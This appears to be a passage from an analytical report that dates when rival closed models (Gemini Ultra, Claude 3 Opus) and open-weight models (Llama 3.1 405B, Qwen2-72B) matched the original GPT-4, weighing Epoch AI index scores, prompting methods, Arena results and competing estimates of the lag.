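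Other open-weight developers progressed faster. Mistral 7B scored within two points of Llama 2 70B with a tenth as many parameters. By November, Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, was less than a point behind Claude 2.1. Yi's score only matched that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, and some of it may have come from tuning for well-known tests.

The closed models were not much better. Claude 2 scored less than two points above GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than six below GPT-4. The interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is wide, and OpenAI had updated that model since March. But rivals were still much closer to GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4.

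Baidu, the Chinese search firm, claimed to have caught up. It had unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. Fortune (2023) called the debut a "rocky start" and quoted a Morningstar analyst who was cautious because he had not seen the product used in real time. On 17 October Baidu introduced Ernie 4.0, and its founder, Robin Li, said it had caught up with GPT-4, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). The Independent quoted him as saying, "It is not inferior in any aspect to GPT-4."

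If Li was right, the first closed rival needed only 217 days from GPT-4's release, about seven months instead of 12. His evidence that day was a demonstration. Mo and Baptista (2023) reported in *China's Baidu unveils new Ernie AI version to rival GPT-4* that Li showed the model writing a martial arts novel in real time and creating advertising material. This may have shown that Ernie could write fluently, but GPT-3.5 could too. A demonstration designed by the developer cannot show parity in every respect, so October 2023 does not count here as the date of a match.

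Inflection AI, an American start-up, was more modest about Inflection-2, which it announced in November. It presented the model as second to GPT-4.

In retrospect, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at the top of its index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus. The index can miss models with too few public test results. But a company with a match for GPT-4 had good reason to let outsiders test it, so such a model is unlikely to have gone unnoticed for long.

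### The memo and the "hopeless" remark

People at the time disagreed about how long OpenAI's lead would last. The most famous argument that it wouldn't last came from a leaked Google document, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 4 May 2023. In it, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the memo had circulated within Google since early April. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed with it. Patel and Ahmad (2023) also disagreed, in their introduction to *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

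Sernau thought the real threat was the crowd of amateurs and academics who had been improving LLaMA since it leaked. They relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores its parameters in large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a grid, while LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and learns a correction built from two much thinner grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. A typical LoRA correction might use one grid of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. With so few numbers to train, people could adapt a model in hours on a single consumer graphics card.

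According to the memo, Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that cost $300 to train, reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard when GPT-4 was the judge, although Sernau called that evaluation method suspect. Koala cost $100, and users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of comparisons. Another project, Open Assistant, received 48.3% of preferences against ChatGPT's 51.7%. Sernau concluded that the best of these models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that small models improving quickly would overtake large ones.

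His evidence didn't support that conclusion. The comparisons were with ChatGPT and Bard, not GPT-4, and they mostly measured which answers people liked. Fine-tuning can quickly make answers more appealing, but knowledge and reasoning depend more on the main training run, as GPT-4's exam results with and without RLHF had suggested. The original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scores 99.60 on Epoch AI's index, 18 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, and $300 of fine-tuning was unlikely to close much of that gap. Llama 2's poor results in July were consistent with this.

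Sernau was right that OpenAI's lead would not last, if a year counts as short, but he was wrong about who would end it. The first clear matches came from Anthropic and Meta, which trained large new models from scratch, an approach Sernau had called "the hard path". Epoch AI estimates that Meta used more compute for Llama 3.1 405B than OpenAI had for GPT-4.

In New Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in India, asked Altman whether an Indian start-up could build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT. "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," Altman replied, as DailyAI quotes him. He added that start-ups should not try, and that it was their job to try anyway. Goyal (2023), in *Totally hopeless but it's your job to try*, reported the exchange on 9 June.

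For the rest of 2023, Altman was right about small teams and much larger ones. Whether he was right after that depends on what "compete" means. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133.13, seven points above GPT-4, and by Epoch AI's estimates took about a sixth as much compute to train. But nine days earlier OpenAI had released the full version of its reasoning model o1, which scores 142.83. DeepSeek had beaten the model OpenAI had when Altman spoke, but had not yet caught up with OpenAI.

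In India on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scores within three points of o1, Altman said people might have taken his earlier remark out of context. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying it belonged to "a very specific time", though he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the one he made in 2023.

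### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI also opened a preview of GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, while its rivals were still trying to match the March version of GPT-4. Turbo raised the standard in two ways, and the commercial one is easier to establish. Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI designed Turbo to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. A competitor that matched the quality of the March version could no longer count on selling at March prices.

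It is less clear how much Turbo raised the standard of quality. Epoch AI has no score for the November preview or the January 2024 update. The version released in April 2024 scores 127.64, which is only 1.7 points above the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a small gain for 13 months, but 5.8 points above the June 2023 version. A rival that compared its model with the June version would therefore have seen OpenAI improve sharply, even though much of that gain only made up for the earlier drop.

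If OpenAI was putting most of its effort into cost and speed, as Cloutier and colleagues believe, rivals had an easier task, because the quality they had to match barely changed for about a year. To overtake OpenAI, however, a company had to beat Turbo, and it is doubtful that even Claude 3 Opus did. Opus beats the March version of GPT-4 but scores 0.7 points less than the April version of Turbo. The index has no score for the November preview, so it cannot show whether Opus was ahead of OpenAI's best model at its release.

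## Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus: the first closed rivals

Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, 267 days after GPT-4's release, and reported that it outperformed every existing model. Hardly anyone outside the company could try it until Google opened it to paying subscribers on 8 February 2024 (day 331). Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March (day 356). Either could count as the first model to match GPT-4. Ultra came earlier, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from Google's own tests, while outsiders' evidence favours Opus.

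### A launch without the model

Gemini came in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano, a small model for phones and other devices. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), reports that Ultra achieved the best results to date on 30 of 32 benchmarks. But in December the best Gemini model available to the public was Pro, which scores nine points below the March version of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Google planned to release Ultra early the next year in a paid version of its chatbot, Bard. Maginative's *Google Unveils Gemini* reported this schedule but still described Google as having the world's most capable general-purpose model.

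Google had renamed the chatbot Gemini by the time subscribers got Ultra. Their model may have differed slightly from the one Google had tested in December. Google gave its models different post-training for the chatbot and for outside developers, according to a later edition of the report. February is therefore the right date for measuring the lag from release, since the December date shows only that Google had a strong model internally by then.

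### 90.0% or 83.7%

Google's best-known evidence was Ultra's score of 90.04% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. Ultra was the first model to beat the 89.8% that the test's creators give for human experts. Google's Gemini web page showed the two models' scores side by side, with a note that the prompting techniques differed.

The difference was large. With OpenAI's 5-shot prompts, the model answered each question once. Google had Ultra write out 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question, each ending in an answer, and counted how many chains agreed. If enough of them did, Google took the most common answer. If not, it ignored all 32 and took the answer that the model rated most likely without any written reasoning. With n for the number of chains that gave the most common answer and τ for the threshold, the rule is

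final answer = the most common answer if n/32 ≥ τ, otherwise the direct answer

If the threshold were 60%, 20 matching chains out of 32 would be enough (62.5%), but 19 would not (59.4%). Google tuned the actual threshold for each model on a part of the test reserved for that purpose. According to the appendix to *Gemini*, written reasoning can make results worse on questions where the chains disagree, so it is safer to use the direct answer for those.

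In November 2023 Google ran GPT-4 through the same procedure. The launch-day edition of *Gemini* has all four scores:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chains with a threshold | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 points |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |

Ultra beat GPT-4 under Google's method and trailed it under the other. The margin was almost the same each time, roughly 380 of about 14,000 questions. Google's method added 6.3 points to Ultra's score but only 0.9 to GPT-4's.

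Part of that contrast may arise because OpenAI and Google tested different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI measured its 86.4% on the pre-trained model, but Google could test only the finished assistant that OpenAI sold to developers, and Google did not name the version in its table. If Google used the June 2023 version, which seems to have been slightly weaker, GPT-4's true gain from the method was larger than 0.9 points.

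Both comparisons are valid. The 32-chain scores show how well the models could do with far more computing per question, which customers did not get by default. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted at the time that Ultra started from a lower 5-shot score, and wondered when Google would build the 32-chain method into its products. The 5-shot scores, on which Ultra fell short of GPT-4, are the better guide to when a rival matched it, because they follow the same conditions as OpenAI's original GPT-4 score.

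### Ultra's other scores

MMLU was one of a dozen text benchmarks on which Google claimed ten records. These are the other results for which it gave a GPT-4 score in the same table. (DROP and the translation test use their own 100-point scales, and the rest are percentages.)

| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Who measured GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.2 | 52.9 | Google |
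| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 83.6 | 83.1 | Google |
| Natural2Code (programming) | 74.9 | 73.9 | Google |
| WMT23 (translation) | 74.4 | 73.8 | Google |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.0 | OpenAI |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 67.0 | OpenAI |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.4 | 80.9 | OpenAI |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 87.8 | 95.3 | OpenAI |

On the benchmarks where Google ran its own tests of GPT-4, Ultra was ahead by a point or less. On 150 problems from recent American mathematics competitions, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of about three problems. These results support a claim of parity but are too close to show that Ultra was better.

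Ultra's larger leads are in the rows where Google used OpenAI's figures from March 2023, and those comparisons are less even. On GSM8K, Ultra's score is for the most common of 32 answers to each question. In the text, Google attributes GPT-4's 92% to the same technique, but its table instead lists some extra training and a prompt with five examples. On HumanEval, GPT-4's 67.0% had become easy to beat. Google's table also has Claude 2 at 70.0% and Gemini Pro at 67.7%, though neither comes close to GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

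Ultra scored 7.5 points below GPT-4 on HellaSwag, but a small amount of extra training reversed the result. Google had kept certain web pages related to the test's practice questions out of Ultra's training data. After a hundred extra training steps on those pages, Ultra scored 96.0% with one example in the prompt, against 92.3% for GPT-4. Google concluded that results on the test depend heavily on what is in the training data, and it called for better tests that have not leaked onto the web.

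The other 20 of the 32 benchmarks covered images, video and speech, and Google claimed the record on every one. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures, Ultra scored 62.4%, more than five points above the previous best. That lead is more convincing than its leads on text, but it has little bearing on whether Ultra matched the GPT-4 of March 2023, because OpenAI had not yet made that model's ability to read images available to the public.

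Epoch AI has not scored Ultra on its index, so the index cannot settle the matter. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, the first Google model to score above the March version of GPT-4 is Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 127.28. Google announced 1.5 Pro in February 2024, a week after it made Ultra available, but the version with that score dates from 14 May. By the index alone, Google took 14 months to match GPT-4.

### Claude 3 Opus

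Anthropic's Claude 3 also came in three sizes, and only the largest, Opus, matched GPT-4. The middle one, Sonnet, scores 119.89 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Claude 2.

According to Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, a review from the week of the release, Anthropic published results that put Opus slightly ahead of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on a range of tests. On MMLU, Anthropic reported 86.8% for Opus, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Ultra. For Ultra, it used Google's own 5-shot score rather than the 90% Google had advertised.

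At least on MMLU, Anthropic seems to have compared Opus with the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The review describes OpenAI's model as GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's best, but 86.4% is the MMLU score that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. The original is the right baseline for dating when a rival reached GPT-4's level, but beating it did not put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Opus also led by only 0.4 points, or about 56 questions, and Ultra's scores show that changing the prompt can shift a result by far more.

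The hands-on tests are more persuasive, because Understanding AI gave both new models the same challenges. Ultra, tested a couple of weeks before Opus, lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several respects. Opus did better than GPT-4 on some tasks and worse on others, and the reviewer found the two too close to pick a winner. He wrote that until then OpenAI had "indisputably" had the best model.

This was one person's judgement on a small number of tasks, but he had no product to sell and had already called a heavily advertised rival a disappointment. Ultra was compared with Turbo, and if Turbo was better than the original GPT-4, a model could lose to it and still be GPT-4-level. The tests therefore show that Ultra was behind OpenAI in February 2024, but not whether it was worse than the GPT-4 of March 2023.

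In late March, Opus narrowly passed GPT-4 Turbo to take first place on Chatbot Arena. This is probably the best independent evidence of Opus's ability, because thousands of voters judged the models without knowing which they were, and the model Opus displaced was OpenAI's newest. The order of the top two means little, since even a ten-point lead on the Arena means winning only 51.4% of the time. But the original GPT-4 from March 2023 was by then well below both, so it is hard to dispute that Opus had reached its level.

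The Arena ranking came about three weeks after Opus's release on 4 March because the site had to collect votes first. It confirmed the performance of a model customers could already buy, so those three weeks don't count towards the lag behind GPT-4.

### How solid are the 352 days?

In mid-2026 Epoch AI reviewed which model had led its index at each point since GPT-4's release. It found that GPT-4 had led for 352 days, longer than any model since, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The lead is 356 days if counted to Opus's public release instead of its version date.

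A difference of four days hardly matters, but Opus's lead is more doubtful because Epoch AI counts any increase in the central estimate, however small, as a change at the top. Opus led by about one point in both the mid-2026 table (126.97 against 125.96) and the recalculated table behind the 352-day finding (126.86 against 125.82), so at least the order stayed the same after a recalculation.

The intervals give less comfort:

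| Model | Mid-2026 table | Table behind the 352-day finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 124.33–131.88 | 124.46–131.94 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 121.50–133.96 | 121.38–133.35 |

In both tables, Opus's entire interval lies inside GPT-4's. By a rough calculation, if the errors in the two scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the chance that Opus is the more capable model would be about 59%. GPT-4's interval extends further above its score than below it, which would bring the chance closer to even. The index is good evidence that the two models were about equally capable, but it only weakly supports the claim that Opus was better.

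Requiring certainty would make the lag implausibly long. The first rival whose entire interval lies above GPT-4's is DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, more than 22 months after GPT-4. By then, several companies had models that were plainly better than the original GPT-4. A rule this strict mainly measures how imprecise GPT-4's own score is, so the central estimates are the more sensible basis for a date, although they don't prove that a rival was ahead.

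The finding is also weaker because two relevant models, including Gemini Ultra, have no score. If Gemini Ultra would have scored above 125.96, GPT-4's lead lasted 331 days instead of 352.

The other is the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. If the preview was as good as the April 2024 version, which scores slightly higher than Opus, it overtook the original GPT-4 after only 237 days. OpenAI would then have kept the lead until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, 464 days (a little over 15 months) after GPT-4's release.

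The 352 days are therefore a fair estimate of how long a rival took to match the original GPT-4, but not of how long OpenAI had the best model, because OpenAI kept improving its models during that time.

### Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5

Two other companies came close to GPT-4 within days of Opus's release. Mistral, which did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4, released Mistral Large 349 days later, on 26 February 2024. Its score of 121.05 is about five points below the March version of GPT-4, so it does not count as a match here. It is less than a point below the June version in both of Epoch AI's tables. If the index is right, a developer who had been using GPT-4 since the summer of 2023 might not have noticed much difference.

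Under the lenient rule that would admit Claude 2, Mistral Large would also qualify, because its interval of 115.53 to 126.48 extends just past GPT-4's central estimate.

Inflection AI announced Inflection-2.5 on 7 March, three days after Opus. The company said the model approached GPT-4's performance, a more modest claim than Google's or Anthropic's. Epoch AI has no score for it, so how close it came is unclear.

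Between 8 February and 7 March, four companies made models at or near GPT-4's level available to the public, so which company was first matters less. Without Opus, the date of the first match would be less certain, but customers would still have had serious alternatives to GPT-4 by about the same time.

### When the rivals finished training

Neither Google nor Anthropic dated the end of training as clearly as OpenAI, which gave August 2022 for GPT-4, but it is still possible to narrow down the dates.

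Anthropic said that Opus's training data ran up to August 2023, so the main training run presumably ended in that month or later. It must have ended by 29 February 2024, the date in the version name. Opus therefore finished training 11 to 19 months after GPT-4 did.

If Anthropic finished Opus in August 2023, at the lower end of this range, it held the model before release for about as long as OpenAI had held GPT-4. The technical gap was then roughly 12 months, like the lag between releases. Any later finish makes the technical gap wider, so 12 months is close to the minimum, and Anthropic's engineers may have been further behind than the release dates suggest.

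It is hard to tell when Anthropic finished the main training run for Opus, which has a stated data cutoff of August 2023. The main run for a model of this size takes months, and developers usually gather most of the text before it starts, so the run probably ended somewhat later than August. The delay was especially long for GPT-4, since most of its data ended in September 2021, about 11 months before OpenAI finished training it. The delay for Opus must have been shorter, because Anthropic released it less than 11 months after its cutoff. However, a stated cutoff can include newer text that the developer added during post-training. If Anthropic did that, the main run could have ended before August 2023.

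The latest possible date for Ultra is firmer, because Google published the model's scores on 6 December 2023 and must have finished the main training run by then. It had also done some post-training, since the HumanEval result is for a version tuned to follow instructions. That puts Google at most 15 or 16 months behind OpenAI. Google collected its scores for GPT-4 in November, so it was probably already testing Ultra that month, which would shorten the gap a little.

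In May 2023 Google said that Gemini was still in training. Unless it meant only the smaller sizes, Ultra was still in training then, and the gap was at least eight months. *Gemini* lists WMT23, the 2023 edition of an annual translation contest, among the recent tests that Google chose because they were unlikely to have leaked into the training text, so Google had probably collected most of that text before the contest material came out.

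| | Earliest end of training | Latest end of training | Training-to-training lag | Lag from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | May 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 8–16 months | 10.9 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 11–19 months | 11.7 months |

The ranges overlap, so Anthropic may have finished first, but Google probably did. Google had Ultra's test results almost three months before Anthropic finalized Opus, and then waited another 64 days before letting the public use Ultra.

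### Who was first?

On announced scores, Google was the first rival to match GPT-4, and by a wide margin if we count from Gemini Ultra's announcement in December. Ultra equalled or slightly beat GPT-4 on most of the text tests that Google ran on both models, and it was clearly ahead on images. Someone who trusts those results could say that Google caught up with GPT-4 in less than nine months.

There are good reasons to choose a later date. Outsiders could not check Ultra's performance until February. The one reviewer who gave both models the same tasks ranked Ultra behind OpenAI's then-current model and Opus level with it. On MMLU under OpenAI's conditions, Ultra scored below GPT-4 and Opus slightly above it. Opus also has an index score and an Arena win, while Ultra has no index score.

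Opus is the first model that outsiders could confirm had matched the original GPT-4, so its release date, 4 March 2024, is the safer one to use. Ultra may well have matched GPT-4 when Google released it 25 days earlier, and its missing score doesn't prove that it was worse. The choice of date makes little difference to customers because the gap is so short.

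## Llama 3.1 405B and the first open-weight rivals

Open-weight models took longer to reach GPT-4's level than proprietary ones. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 497 days (16.3 months) after GPT-4's release and 141 days after Claude 3 Opus. It was the first open-weight model to score above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and its release is the usual date given for when open-weight models caught up. That date is reasonable but not very firm, because Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had come within a quarter of a point of GPT-4 on the index six weeks earlier, while on some other tests the open models were still well behind OpenAI's that summer.

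### From Mixtral to Llama 3.1

At the end of 2023, the best open-weight models were about as good as GPT-3.5. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released on 11 December, scores 117.71 on Epoch AI's index, just below the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 117.87. Over the next seven and a half months, the best open-weight score rose by 11 points, while the best closed score rose by only four, at least among the models Epoch AI has scored.

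| Model and developer | Weights published (2024) | Days after GPT-4 | ECI (interval) | Rough chance of being better than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Meta | 18 April | 401 | 122.65 (120.47–126.55) | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek | 7 May | 420 | 124.41 (120.71–128.71) | 37% |
| Qwen2-72B, Alibaba | 7 June | 451 | 125.71 (122.38–129.93) | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | 23 July | 497 | 129.05 (126.47–133.63) | 76% |
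| Mistral Large 2, Mistral | 24 July | 498 | 127.60 (125.34–132.47) | 65% |

The last column compares each model with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (125.96), using the same rough calculation that gave Claude 3 Opus a 59% chance. By this estimate, the case for Llama 3.1 405B is stronger than the case for Opus, because Llama leads GPT-4 by three points and Opus leads it by only one.

Llama 3 70B, which beats the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the index, did less well on clembench, an independent test of how models act over several steps. *clembench-2024* (2024) reports that the best open-weight model was 55 points behind the best closed one in June 2023, 41 points behind in November, and 25 points behind in May 2024, when Llama 3 70B was easily the best open model. Some of that progress came from open models learning to follow the test's formatting rules. The best closed models had not improved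 on this test over the year, so the remaining gap suggests that Llama 3 70B had not matched even the older GPT-4 on interactive tasks, and that open models were further behind on these tasks than on exam questions.

### Was Qwen2-72B first?

Qwen2-72B scores 0.25 points below GPT-4. Scores can change by more than that when Epoch AI recalculates the index. For example, the November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 rose from 128.50 in the October 2025 table to 128.85 in the mid-2026 table. If Qwen2-72B is counted as matching GPT-4, the lag is 451 days, or 14.8 months.

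There is still some reason to prefer the July date, because a smaller model can gain more from training on test material. Meta measured this effect while building Llama 3 by adding the practice questions of two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, to the last stage of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the whole family, reports that this improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible.

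Meta says it left such practice sets out of the final-stage data for the models it released, and there is no evidence here that Alibaba included them. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model falls between the two sizes Meta tested, but a near-tie with GPT-4 is weaker evidence when it comes from a smaller model.

Mistral Large 2 also passed GPT-4, so without Llama 3.1 405B the strict July date would have been only one day later. Under the lenient rule that would admit Claude 2 among the closed models, the first open-weight match is Llama 3 70B, with a lag of 13.2 months, because the top of its interval is just above GPT-4's central estimate. The plausible ways of reading the index therefore differ by about three months.

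For some users, the licence mattered more than those three months. Epoch AI lists Qwen2-72B as free of restrictions and Mistral Large 2 as open for non-commercial use only, so a company could not build a product on Mistral's model under that licence. Llama 3.1 came with a policy that forbids military and harmful uses, although Time noted that such terms are hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model. Meta could afford to give the weights away because selling access to models was not its business, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that July.

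Size was another obstacle. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, far more than any single AI chip could hold at the time, so few people could run it at home even though anyone could download it. Qwen2-72B takes up 144 gigabytes.

### Meta's own results

Meta's paper concludes that Llama 3.1 405B performs on a par with leading models such as GPT-4. The "GPT-4" in its main table of results is the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so Meta was comparing its model with something newer than the GPT-4 of March 2023. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

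| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.8 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| MGSM (the same in several languages) | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
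| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| InfiniteBench (very long texts) | 83.4 | 72.1 | 82.5 | – |

On the full list of 16 results, Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo on 14 and tied on one. It lost only on a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text. Against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, it won nine and lost seven. Meta also asked people to compare the models' answers. They rated Llama about level with the January GPT-4 Turbo, and its results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed.

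These are Meta's own tests, and the selection may have suited its models. In the same table, the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4 Turbo on ten of the 16 tests, yet Epoch AI gives the 70B model a score of 125.52, two points below the April 2024 version of Turbo and slightly below the original GPT-4. Winning most of the tests in Meta's table is therefore not enough to show that a model matched GPT-4 Turbo.

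The MMLU score is better evidence, since Meta used five worked examples (5-shot), as OpenAI had in March 2023. Llama scored 87.3%, which is 0.9 points, or about 126 questions, above the original GPT-4's 86.4%. It also scored higher than Opus and Gemini Ultra did 5-shot. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 before RLHF, while Meta tested its finished assistant, but that difference probably did not help Llama, since if anything RLHF tends to lower exam results.

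Meta's paper also gives some indication of when training ended. Meta drew its training text from sources with knowledge up to the end of 2023, so the main run presumably finished after that, at least 16 months after OpenAI finished GPT-4. It must also have finished well before the release, because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller models during their post-training and released them all on the same day.

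The technical gap was probably longer than the 16.3 months between releases. The two would be equal only if Meta had held its model back for as long as OpenAI held GPT-4. In that case, Meta's main training run would have ended between 11 December 2023 and 10 January 2024, almost as soon as the last of its training text existed.

The upper limit on the lag is measured from the end of GPT-4's training. Cloutier and colleagues state that training ended 218 days before release, which would be 8 August 2022 and fits OpenAI's mention of early August. The lag from that date is 715 days, or 23.5 months.

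### Epoch AI's estimate in 2024

The best-known estimate of the open-weight lag comes from a November 2024 Epoch AI study led by Ben Cottier. According to Time, the study found that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, and that open models in general were about a year behind the best closed ones.

Cottier's team started from hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the benchmark scores of the top open and closed models of each period. The benchmarks included tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. A lag in these scores is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and the first open model matching it. The team also compared how much compute open and closed models had used as a second indicator of ability, although an open model with better methods can match a closed one with less compute.

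The 16-month figure is the same as the lag from release used here. The one-year figure is a more general measure, the age of the closed models that the best open model of late 2024 could match. One year before the study was November 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in preview.

Neither figure shows how much the lag varied by task. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the study found lags of 5 to 22 months. With a range that wide, the choice of benchmark can affect the measured lag far more than the choice of Qwen2-72B or Llama 3.1 405B as the first match. Epoch AI later cited the same range in its work on models that fit on consumer graphics cards, and added that the real lag for small models may be somewhat longer because their developers are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

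Epoch AI's researchers saw the lag as time for governments and AI companies to study what the best closed models can do before anyone can download an equivalent. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, so it is safest to plan for the shortest plausible lag. For GPT-4, that would be 13 months based on the index, or less for some tasks.

### Tests that give other dates

Results on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, support the July date. A model writes a program for each problem, gets five attempts to improve it, and is scored on its best result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* presents results for the major models since 2023 and concludes that it took more than a year for Llama 3.1 405B to match GPT-4's ability.

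That comparison starts from 13 June 2023, because the March version of GPT-4 could not take in enough text for the test. Llama was released 406 days, or 13.3 months, later. Adding the three months since GPT-4 first came out gives the familiar 16 months. The agreement with Epoch AI's index is encouraging, since developers are unlikely to have trained for problems this odd. However, the two measures are not fully independent, because WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in the index.

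Cloutier and colleagues retested the old models in 2026 and arrived at later dates. On their four-benchmark average, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, Llama 3.1 405B 86, DeepSeek-V3 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. They conclude that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, and that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o that December, 227 days after GPT-4o's release. They also think GPT-4o was hardly smarter than the original GPT-4. If so, their scores would suggest that no open model matched the original until December either, about 21 months after its release.

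The claim about GPT-3.5 Turbo is hard to accept. Mistral had released a larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, on 17 April 2024. In Meta's table it beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on three of the same four benchmarks:

| Test | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| HumanEval | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 49.2 |

Cloutier and colleagues chose one leading open model at a time, a choice they call subjective. They go straight from Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B, so an open model that caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in between would not have affected their date.

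Their result for GPT-4o is more serious, because it conflicts with Meta's scores. A 9.5-point difference in the average of four tests means a total difference of 38 points. By Meta's figures, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o are within about a point of each other on GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. Nearly all of the 38 points would then have to come from the fourth test, TriviaQA, which measures factual recall. It is hard to believe that a model of this size would do so much worse than GPT-4o on trivia.

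More likely, Cloutier and colleagues got lower scores for Llama on the other tests too. They ran the open models on the software and hardware of the time, with the developers' recommended settings. Meta may have found prompts that suited its model better, or the model may have lost some accuracy when others ran it. If so, the scores from Cloutier and colleagues could be closer to what an ordinary user got in 2024, and Meta's closer to the model's best performance.

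A third calculation has the open models catching up with Claude 3 Opus only at the end of 2024. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. From 324 open models, the calculation keeps the 23 that beat every open model before them and applies the formula

gap = D − T

where D is the day the open model came out and T is the earliest day on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. For DeepSeek-V3 the closed model is Opus and the gap is 9.8 months, the widest of all 23. Llama 3.1 405B must therefore be below Opus on this index, whereas on Epoch AI's it is two points above.

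The difficulty of the tests is the most likely cause here. The version of the index that yaroslavvb used is built around benchmarks that are still hard for 2026 models. Models from 2023 and early 2024 score so low on it that a few lucky answers can change their order. yaroslavvb warns of this and had to remove one model, Solar Mini, because the index implausibly ranked it above stronger models of its time. Epoch AI's index also includes older, easier tests, so it is the better guide to this period.

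The same formula gives very different results with Epoch AI's scores. By those scores, the first closed model to reach DeepSeek-V3's level was OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, which shortens the gap from 9.8 months to 3.4. The first to reach Llama 3.1 405B's level was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a gap of 33 days.

Those 33 days and the 497 days since GPT-4 are both measured for Llama 3.1 405B on the same index. They differ so much because closed models improved very little between March 2023 and the spring of 2024. Llama 3.1 405B matched the original GPT-4 after 497 days, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo after 105, and GPT-4o after 71, although its lead over GPT-4o is a negligible 0.14 points.

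## How far computing power set the pace

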